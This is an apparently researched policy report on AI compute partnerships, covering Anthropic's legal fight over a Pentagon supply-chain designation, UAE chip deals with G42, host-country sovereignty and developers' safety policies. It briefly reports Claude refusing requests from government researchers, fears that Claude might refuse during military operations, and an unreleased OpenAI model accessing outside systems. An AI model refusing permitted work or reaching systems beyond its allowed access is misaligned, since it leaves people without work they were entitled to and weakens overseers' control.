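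On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin read the law in her case as requiring a bad motive, such as intent to sabotage, while the appeals judges held that the law in theirs requires only a reasonable finding of risk. They thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice.

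The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused requests from researchers at a government agency. Lin's order describes what appears to be the same episode, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also relied on Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to send updates to it. Because every developer trains its own models and nearly every model sometimes refuses a request, this reading of the law would let a government exclude almost any AI company it disliked.

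The September ruling still stood at the end of November, as the full appeals court appears not to have decided whether to rehear the case. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government asked the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

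Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated on television on 20 November that Anthropic's products are "definitely supply chain risks". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic forbids battlefield management and weapons development. Lin says the company was insisting on much narrower restrictions when the talks broke down. Anthropic's shares were falling towards their offer price that morning, but the fall began before Michael spoke, so it is poor evidence that officials can push down a developer's value.

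#### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters have a reasonable point about accountability, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. A commander also needs to know before a battle what the software will do. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company can decline the government's business but can't expect to be part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

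This justifies cancelling the contract, a step Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but it doesn't seem to justify telling a contractor not to use Claude for its payroll. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former national security officials from both parties' administrations warned that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could bring this label. The officials have the better argument, because the penalty went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to stop relying on Claude.

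The campaign has had mixed results in gaining a say over Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use, though it might have done so for any important customer. It has kept the last two and says that this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The appeals judges expected a smaller loss when they declined to suspend the designation in April, and wrote of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Investors then put $81.3 billion into Anthropic while the designation was still in force. Other developers now know roughly how much money they could lose by holding out, and a smaller one that depended on federal contracts could hardly have done so for nine months.

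The US government also has power over scaling plans through chip licences. In July, during the dispute, the Commerce Department left Anthropic off its list of companies that can bring chips into the UAE without a licence, possibly because Anthropic had no data centre planned there. Nobody has shown a connection with the dispute, but a developer that wants to build abroad would be unwise to ignore the possibility.

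### Abu Dhabi's influence in Washington

Partners can also influence the government that is supposed to supervise them. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE is a large investor in American developers while AI is holding up the American stock market, and that Microsoft and the investment company Silver Lake own shares in G42 and are influential in Washington. All of them would lose money if the Commerce Department cut off G42's chips. This influence is legal and fairly open, and it makes officials less likely to make a tough decision, even if they understand the risks well.

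A purchase from the president's family raises more serious questions. Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million, according to EnterpriseAM. The Wall Street Journal, which revealed the deal in early 2026, reported that Eric Trump signed it four days before his father took office in January 2025, and that $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family companies. It also reported that Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, backed the buyer. Four months after the signing, President Trump announced the Abu Dhabi campus, and by the end of 2025 his officials had approved G42's first large purchase of chips.

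Democratic lawmakers have asked whether the money influenced those approvals. So far, the public record shows the purchase, the order of events and that some of the people who paid the family also wanted the chips. It doesn't show that anyone offered or asked for chips in return. World Liberty denies any connection, and Trump has said he didn't know about the investment.

Saudi Arabia's state company Humain received the same approval as G42 in November 2025, but only the UAE later got a standing exemption from licensing. This difference fits the suspicion, but there are innocent explanations too, including the military ties and export controls that BIS cited. June Park, the political economist, told EnterpriseAM that timing may also have mattered, since the UAE reached its framework agreement with Washington six months before Saudi Arabia did.

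If the suspicion is right, Abu Dhabi gained influence over the export licences that are meant to constrain its own data centres, and developers' safety policies would not protect against that. Before the November elections, Democrats promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. From January they can use subpoenas to find out which officials knew about the purchase when they approved the chips.

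## Whether host countries gain AI capability or mainly house it

Abu Dhabi has worked hard to bring advanced chips into the country, but chips housed there can still be used mostly by foreign customers. Emirati officials hope AI will be the industry that follows oil. A sceptic would say they are supplying American companies with cheap power, land and money.

### What host governments hope to gain

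Oil income rises and falls with the oil price, and electric cars and renewable energy make future demand for oil uncertain. UA.News explains that a data centre lets a Gulf state sell its energy in another form. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who runs G42's international business, says in Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* that the UAE wants "to export intelligence responsibly as we have long exported energy".

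Governments also fear going without AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries that don't adopt AI widely could lose competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty. It also says that no country can claim to be self-sufficient in AI, so a small, rich state needs a partner. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region, says in WAM's *UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress* (2026) that talks with Emirati officials began in 2023, partly over whether the world would have enough chips and energy.

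Hosting might also protect a country from being cut off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that cheap energy, a large market or valuable data could deter a supplier from withdrawing. It warns that a country may be able to use this leverage only once, because suppliers would then look elsewhere.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) claims that the countries hosting AI data centers will shape who controls AI and what values it contains. This is plausible for the United States, which also has the developers, but for other hosts it depends on what they can do with the computing hardware.

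### Four things a host can gain

From least to most, a host country might gain:

1. **Jobs and rent:** wages, taxes and payments for land, buildings and electricity.
2. **Use of models:** its ministries, companies and residents can run a developer's models on the developer's terms.
3. **Control of compute:** the state or its companies decide what the chips run and for whom. If no other state or foreign company can stop them, the country has sovereign compute.
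4. **The ability to train and change frontier models:** this takes researchers and data as well as chips.

A country can use models without hosting a data centre, and it can house thousands of chips without controlling any of them.

Companies sell "sovereign AI" without much agreement on what it means. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that people use the term for national language models, chip factories and rules on storing data locally. According to CIO Dive, the same study found that OpenAI's offering might widen local access to its models but gives the buyer no more control over the underlying systems.

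The jobs and rent from hosting data centres are modest by Emirati standards. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would bring in about $530 million at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is the price of 7.5 million barrels of oil at $70 a barrel, an amount the UAE pumped in two or three days before the war with Iran. A data centre also needs few workers once it is built.

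Chip owners can earn much more, although they have to buy new hardware every few years. Anthropic's leases from SpaceXAI, for example, cost up to $15 billion a year. The UAE's income from Stargate UAE therefore depends heavily on who owns the chips there, which the partners don't appear to have made public.

### How few countries control AI compute

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) ask how much AI compute is on a country's territory and what nationality its owners and chip vendors are. They counted the "regions", or clusters of linked data centres, of nine cloud companies that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. The table combines counts from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* and Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which both draw on this research.

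| Test | Countries that pass |
|---|---|
| AI chips in a public cloud region on its territory | 33 |
| Chips suited to training as well as running models | 24 |
| Regions that domestic companies own and run | The US, China and a handful of European countries |
| AI chips from domestic suppliers | The US and China |

The EU has 27 of the 132 regions with AI chips. But European companies run only six such regions worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Non-European companies must therefore run at least 21 of the EU's 27.

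These counts are rough, because a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The census also leaves out smaller cloud companies such as G42's Core42. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* partly corrects for size by weighting 775 data centre projects outside the United States by investment. It gives an initial estimate that American companies operate 48 per cent of the total by investment.

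The operator's nationality also matters legally. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the US CLOUD Act can require American providers to hand over data they control in any country, and that a Chinese law requires Chinese companies to help their intelligence services abroad. Government records stored locally can therefore still be within reach of a foreign court.

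### Who gets the UAE's chips

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. Neither government appears to have published a final split, and the July 2026 rule doesn't set one. The draft figures are therefore the best guide to what the negotiators intended, but they don't show how many chips anyone has received.

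Qatar's deal gives its national company, QAI, one third of the chips, a larger share than G42 would get under the draft, but of a smaller total. QAI would get 100,000 chips through 2028, as many as G42 would get each year.

The 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 can train models about as fast as 88,000 H100s, or 5 per cent of the computing power OpenAI was using a month later. G42's full-year share under the draft would have been about 14 per cent.

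G42 can't use even these chips entirely as it likes, because it plans to let American officials track their use. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that the tracking could give Washington "total transparency" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). Helberg also said that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China.

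TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* borrows two terms for the power that comes with controlling a hub. The "panopticon effect" is the ability to watch what passes through it, and the "chokepoint effect" is the ability to cut others off. Washington would have some of both in Abu Dhabi. G42 has real control because it can choose among permitted customers and uses, but this falls well short of sovereign compute.

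Brookings (2026) considers full sovereignty impractical for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", which includes finding several suppliers for each part of the system. The UAE did nearly the opposite when it cut its AI ties with China to get American chips. This left the country with fewer alternatives, though it may still have been the right choice because Huawei had little to sell.

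### The ADNOC agreement

The agreement that ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI signed on 2 November 2026 is a good example of what the UAE gets in return. It makes ADNOC the first energy company to use OpenAI Frontier, a platform for coordinating AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps). Despite its name, the platform doesn't let customers build frontier models.

ADNOC will first use OpenAI's models to plan oil fields. Its engineers now study the rock, the surface facilities and the economics one after another. The models are meant to analyze all three together, using decades of data from thousands of wells, and Gulf News reports that ADNOC expects to prepare complex plans in hours instead of months. In a second application, agents will continuously forecast supply, demand and prices to estimate each barrel's value before it leaves the ground.

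In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42*, ADNOC said the system would run OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE, and that ADNOC's experts would "retain oversight of consequential decisions". Sam Altman said the system would help ADNOC "move faster, operate more efficiently and make better decisions". The parties don't appear to have published the price, the model version or what would happen if OpenAI withdrew the model.

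Abu Dhabi bodies made three other agreements with OpenAI that day. One, with a G42 subsidiary, runs for five years and covers AI in government, business and education. Another launched a project to turn government rules into a form that AI can use to check applications. The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* points out that the "AI-native government" is still a goal and that only one pilot exists, for food imports.

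That pilot also matters for security. It already runs OpenAI's technology on chips in Emirati data centres, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*. OpenAI has therefore presumably put some model weights in the UAE, though not necessarily those of its most capable model.

These agreements give the UAE extensive use of models. Running them locally helps with data laws and keeps the service going if an undersea cable is cut, but OpenAI still decides what the models do. ADNOC has more control over ENERGYai, which it developed with the Abu Dhabi company AIQ to study oil reservoirs. If OpenAI left, ADNOC could probably keep running ENERGYai but would find Frontier harder to replace, especially if its engineers had stopped doing the separate studies.

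### Whether the UAE could train a frontier model

The UAE has trained large models before. In 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights trained on 3.5 trillion text fragments. Training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per fragment. That is roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

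The institute rented the chips for that run from Amazon. At typical efficiency, G42's 35,000 approved chips could repeat it in about two days. With those chips, the UAE could do a training run that was big by the standards of a few years ago. But a frontier developer needs far more compute for experiments, and researchers who know which ones are worth trying. The November agreements include staff training and joint development of AI tools for ADNOC, but the public descriptions don't mention OpenAI teaching anyone to train a frontier model.

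Oil gives the UAE a hopeful but imperfect precedent. A foreign company obtained the concession for Abu Dhabi's oil in 1939, and the state took a majority share of production in 1974. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares today's contest over AI with the fight for sovereign oil. However, Abu Dhabi would still have had its oil if the foreign company had left, whereas chips age quickly and their replacements come from abroad.

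### France and Kenya

France has a serious developer but much less compute. Mistral, a Paris company, trains its own models and publishes the weights of many of them, so France is closer than the UAE to being able to train and change frontier models. But the Carnegie Endowment finds that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to have less computing power than Anthropic's Indiana site. It expects France's planned gigawatt-scale projects to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

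One of those projects shows how hard it is to avoid foreign partners. In May 2025 Mistral, Nvidia, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the French public investment bank announced a 1.4 GW campus near Paris. France would supply the site and the developer, and the United States would supply the chips. The UAE would invest, which might give it a claim on French AI infrastructure similar to the claim foreigners have on the UAE's.

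Kenya isn't among the 33 countries in the Oxford count, which includes only one African country, South Africa. Kenyan start-ups such as Qhala and Amini work at night because renting chips overseas is cheaper then, The Decoder reports. They can still use advanced models, and Kenya doesn't have to find $30 billion for a data centre. But Kenya has little to bargain with if a supplier raises prices or withdraws.

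Cassava Technologies plans five data centres in Africa with support from Nvidia and Google, but it estimates that they would meet only a fraction of the continent's needs. The price of computing probably matters more to a country like Kenya than hosting a gigawatt campus.

### What G42 would give up to become American

To keep buying chips without a licence after April 2027, G42 must become a US company or get its approval renewed. EnterpriseAM suggests that becoming a US company could mean registering in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or putting G42's most sensitive parts under American control with a separate board.

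Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report from July that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. In September, Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about a majority stake. G42 says only that it already has substantial American ties and continuously assesses its prospects.

Abu Dhabi would give up the least by registering the company in Delaware, because Sheikh Tahnoun could keep control, so the move would do little to reassure American officials worried about who controls it. A majority sale would address that concern, but Abu Dhabi would lose its national champion and its best evidence that a country other than the United States or China can be a major AI power.

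Bringing G42 under American law would hurt its business. G42 offers governments in the Middle East and Africa "sovereign AI", which lets them use its chips while keeping legal and political control over the work. As an American company, G42 would fall under the CLOUD Act. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American would "fatally compromise" the offer.

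Leber is probably right about customers who mainly worry about American law. But G42's promise is already weaker than it sounds, since the company plans to let American officials see how its clusters are used and needs their permission for new chips. A separate American unit wouldn't solve the problem either, because Washington would want it to hold the same advanced chips that sovereign customers would want kept out of it.

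If G42 stays Emirati and its approval lapses, sellers will again need licences to supply it. BIS could grant those quickly, slowly or not at all, and that uncertainty would make the campus much harder to plan and finance. The US government could also ask for something in return for renewal. EnterpriseAM notes that the administration likes to take stakes in strategic companies, as it did with Intel.

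The UAE could also let American companies bring in more of the chips. The approvals for OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft don't expire in April, so these companies could presumably go on equipping the campus if G42 neither received nor used the chips. The UAE would still collect rent and be able to use the models, but it would give up most of its control over the compute.

June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to keep its present status than to restructure G42. Renewal looks likely because both governments want the campus. It would also give BIS a chance to add conditions missing from the July rule, such as a security standard, while G42 still needs something from the agency.

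### What spreads without a partnership

A country that mainly wants to use AI may not need to host it. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a common test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of text) in about two years. Kenyan start-ups benefit from lower prices without their government negotiating anything. The newest models remain expensive, but much of what a tax office or a clinic needs from AI doesn't require them.

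Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give users more freedom than the ADNOC agreement does. Nobody can withdraw a model after a country has downloaded it, and local engineers can retrain it for their own language or laws. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's AI university built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

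Such a model can run on a single server. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, and a server with eight Nvidia B300s has more than two terabytes of memory. Serving a whole population would take many such servers, which Kenya would have to buy or rent. The supply of new open-weight models isn't guaranteed. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, which could stop publishing them, and open-weight models could fall further behind those of the leading developers.

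Four months matters most in cyber security. A model that finds software flaws well helps attackers as well as defenders, so developers restrict access to their models' strongest cyber capabilities, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers.

Other countries still benefit when those testers find a flaw in Windows and Microsoft repairs it for everyone, but they benefit much less if the flaw is in software that only their own power grid or tax office uses. If open-weight models catch up in cyber skills as quickly as in other areas, attackers will be able to download models with similar abilities within months, whether or not a country outside the group has found the flaws in its own software by then.

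Partnership may help here in a way that cheap models can't. Entrepreneur Middle East's *ADNOC Makes AI History With OpenAI and G42 Partnership* (2026) reports that ADNOC's agreement includes cybersecurity improvements through OpenAI's Daybreak Blue initiative. The public descriptions don't specify which model ADNOC will get or how much it will be allowed to do. But a state oil company with a multi-year contract is much better placed to ask for early access than a Kenyan electricity company that rents its computing by the hour.

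## What developers' plans and safety policies promise, and who can enforce it

Developers publish safety policies on how they will handle dangerous models and announce how many gigawatts of infrastructure they will build, but they rarely connect the two. A developer can promise to protect its model weights without disclosing which partners' buildings will hold them. Most of the laws behind such promises apply to the model and include little about the buildings where it is kept.

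### What the safety policies cover

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first one that September, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. In a typical policy, the developer picks some dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model reaches a set threshold, the developer has to add safeguards before going further. Moving the model to a new country or taking money from a new investor doesn't normally start this process, even if it makes the model's weights easier to steal.

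OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers four risks: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI counts harm as severe if, for example, a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage. A bloodless coup by a developer's own managers or a slow build-up of market power would fit this scheme badly.

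The framework also has a short chapter on security. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and protects the buildings that host them with "access controls and inspections". The chapter doesn't list encryption while the model runs, but the list isn't meant to be complete and OpenAI may do more. The framework doesn't explain which host countries are acceptable, what a host government may do inside a data centre, or how OpenAI chooses a partner.

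OpenAI was more direct about power in its 2018 Charter, where it promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The second promise could work against the first, because it would leave one fewer independent developer. The Charter has no tests or thresholds for either promise, so it is hard to say what would break them.

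OpenAI uses a separate Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems. The company was tightening restrictions on its own research systems, which is sensible but has little to do with partners.

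Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published policies based on what their models can do. Google's framework matches dangerous capabilities to RAND's security levels, so outsiders at least know what kind of attacker Google has in mind. These companies own much of their infrastructure, so they rent from fewer providers. But Google and Microsoft also run other developers' models in their data centres, and a policy about Google's own models doesn't obviously protect the Anthropic models it hosts.

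### When a risk is missing from the infrastructure plan

OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion investment over four years. It named SoftBank, Oracle and Abu Dhabi's MGX as the other initial investors, and promised American jobs and protection for US and allied national security. It didn't mention that a partner might steal something or want influence over decisions. Anthropic made a similar announcement in November 2025, of $50 billion of data centres in Texas and New York, and said it had chosen the builder, Fluidstack, for its speed.

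These announcements are advertisements, and companies don't use press releases to explain how someone could steal from them, so the omission proves little. It is more useful to ask whether a developer's safety policy still applies at a partner's facilities.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own safety policy. Anthropic had promised security that would stop corporate espionage teams, among others. Its models run in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, whose staff have physical access to the machines. Habryka thought that if a team inside one of those companies tried to copy the model weights, it would probably succeed.

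Amazon and Google are very unlikely to commit such a theft themselves. Each owns a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and would lose much of it if anyone found out. That does less to deter a few employees working for someone else, and the policy was supposed to describe what attackers could do, whatever their motives. Habryka's argument therefore seems right as a reading of the promise, though the danger is smaller than it sounds. A host government with no stake in the developer is more worrying.

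### The promise that Anthropic weakened

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. If the company had followed this commitment strictly, inadequate security at a partner's site could have stopped a training run.

Anthropic gave up many of its earlier commitments in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and turned some protections into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was RAND's SL4 security level, which is meant to stop most operations by the leading cyber powers. Anthropic also introduced a list of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from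 its models.

Anthropic's reason was that some promises make sense only if competitors make them too. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead. The argument has some merit, but it is an argument for regulation, because every developer can use it, and if they all do, nobody builds SL4 data centres. GovAI also points out that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had, and that it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

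The change removed a fairly clear rule for partner sites. Before the change, an outsider could have asked whether a site's security was good enough for the model there and, if it wasn't, told Anthropic to stop. Now the outsider can mostly ask for a better explanation in the next report. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework".

Anthropic has since strengthened the checks on those reports. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate sections on external review and on what the company may redact.

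Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, months after it had dropped the commitment, so the weaker promise doesn't show that the company became less willing to stop. But the pause was voluntary, and nobody outside the company could have forced it.

### A limit on customers that cost money

Anthropic's best-documented sacrifice is barring companies under Chinese control from buying its models, wherever those companies operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data and help the intelligence services, even through a subsidiary abroad.

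Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that Anthropic's rule covers organisations more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. An ownership threshold is easy to apply but also fairly easy to get around. If a Chinese investor owned 49 per cent of a Singapore company and a friend owned another 5 per cent, they would have effective control, but the company might still fall outside the rule.

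TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible cost of the ban at hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $5 billion, so this was probably several per cent of sales. No government had ordered the ban, and Anthropic says it is the only frontier developer with such a rule. The ban is good evidence that the company will give up revenue to keep its models from a customer it considers dangerous.

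The rule is less effective than its wording suggests. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes "transfer stations", services that pass requests from China through accounts in other countries. Anthropic looks for signs such as the time zone on a user's computer and closes the accounts it identifies this way. Using such a service reportedly violates Anthropic's terms but does not break American or Chinese law, so the company has to enforce the rule alone.

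### What the share prospectus disclosed

Anthropic told the public far more about its partners when it sold shares than it had in any safety policy. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for SpaceX.

The length of Anthropic's list of risks is weak evidence that the company is careful. A company that has warned investors of a danger is harder to sue if that danger occurs, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, saying that such long lists are common. The specific numbers in the filing are more useful than the length of the list.

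Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Its arrangement with SpaceXAI has grown well beyond the earlier $15 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the total at up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. At that rate, leaving the SpaceXAI capacity idle for two weeks would cost about $1.4 billion.

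Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the amended prospectus, reports that Anthropic had committed about $895 billion by the end of September. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares, so it could afford to stop for a while. But management told investors that revenue must grow rapidly to meet the commitments.

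Anthropic described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warned that they can see its prices and might favour their own models. Their sales of Claude to their own customers brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

Selling through other companies affects safety as well as profit. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* highlights Anthropic's admission that customer checks vary by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep out malicious users. If nearly half of sales go through companies that bill customers themselves, the ban on Chinese-controlled buyers depends partly on how carefully those companies check their customers.

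EnterpriseAM found that Anthropic's investor disclosure mentions the Gulf only in notes on where its shares may be marketed, despite Amodei's earlier worry about Gulf investors' soft power. Anthropic's lawyers may have thought the stakes too small to matter to shareholders, and they may be right. But the omission shows the limits of relying on investor disclosure, which covers risks to the share price. A host state might influence a safety decision without hurting the share price.

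#### Who has the votes

Anthropic's share structure protects it against control by its partners. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC therefore couldn't gain control when they bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

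The same structure puts one of the world's most capable developers largely in the hands of seven people. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. This arrangement should appeal more to someone who mainly fears pressure from Amazon or Abu Dhabi than to someone who fears a small group of insiders with very capable AI.

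### Applying the four questions

The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic because they depend most on partners and have the fullest documents. It applies the earlier questions to risks from sites, partners and concentrated power, and leaves out precautions that concern only a model's behaviour.

| Developer | Does it name the risk? | Did the risk change a choice? | Did it accept a cost? | Can anyone outside enforce it? |
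|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly. Theft of weights and entry to hosting buildings, but no host state or investor (OpenAI) | Nothing found in the framework (OpenAI) | Nothing found in the framework (OpenAI) | Partly. It uses the framework to meet Californian and EU law (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | Mostly. Cloud providers' conflicting roles (Hindustan Times), but not Gulf investors (EnterpriseAM) | Yes for customers (Anthropic) and partners' votes (Anthropic); nothing found for sites | Yes. Revenue in the hundreds of millions (TRT World) | Hardly. The safety policy is voluntary (Anthropic) |

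Anthropic does better than OpenAI, partly because it had to publish a prospectus. OpenAI has the right to keep a model away from a partner's site, but no public case of it using that right has turned up. Neither company has shown that it chose a smaller site or gave up a share of the world's compute because it thought its own position was too strong.

### Laws about models

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering sites. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September at about $35 billion,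 which would make its maximum fine about $1 billion.

The Act's accompanying code of practice is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to keep an internal register of the devices and locations where they store weights, and to report a serious theft within days. The code also lists concentration of power as a risk to consider, but not among the four that developers must always assess. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI whether weights for a model sold in Europe are also in Abu Dhabi, and how well OpenAI protects them there. It couldn't send inspectors to Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent, and the Act doesn't let it reject a partner.

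California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This makes their voluntary promises legally binding, but only for what they actually wrote. California's attorney general could sue OpenAI if it didn't inspect its hosting buildings at all, because OpenAI wrote that it does, but couldn't object to the choice of Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI's promises don't cover. Developers can therefore reduce their legal risk by keeping their promises vague.

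California's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI that much about every 14 minutes under their contract. A developer must report stolen weights as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so it would not have to report a spy who copied a model without causing either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish how they handle severe risks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The act's rules are also based on the model, as are those in the national law that OpenAI wants. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory "capability-based" federal rules and promises support for state bills until Congress acts. Such rules would be a clear improvement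 on voluntary policies. But if they depended only on capability, they would ignore location, and the same rules would apply to a model whether it was in Virginia or in a building near an air base that Iran has attacked.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can go to court to enforce it.

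Nvidia has signed the accord, so it includes at least one major supplier as well as that supplier's customers. Press accounts of the accord don't mention sites, host governments or investors. An outside auditor could examine all three if a company's board asked. The president who oversees the accord also presented the Abu Dhabi campus as an achievement, so he seems unlikely to insist on an audit.

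That month, Amodei proposed a stronger check: outside evaluators would work inside the developers, where they could see more than a finished model. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its competitors did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. thezvi notes that this is the only part of the plan Anthropic will carry out on its own, and that Anthropic wants the rest to apply across the industry.

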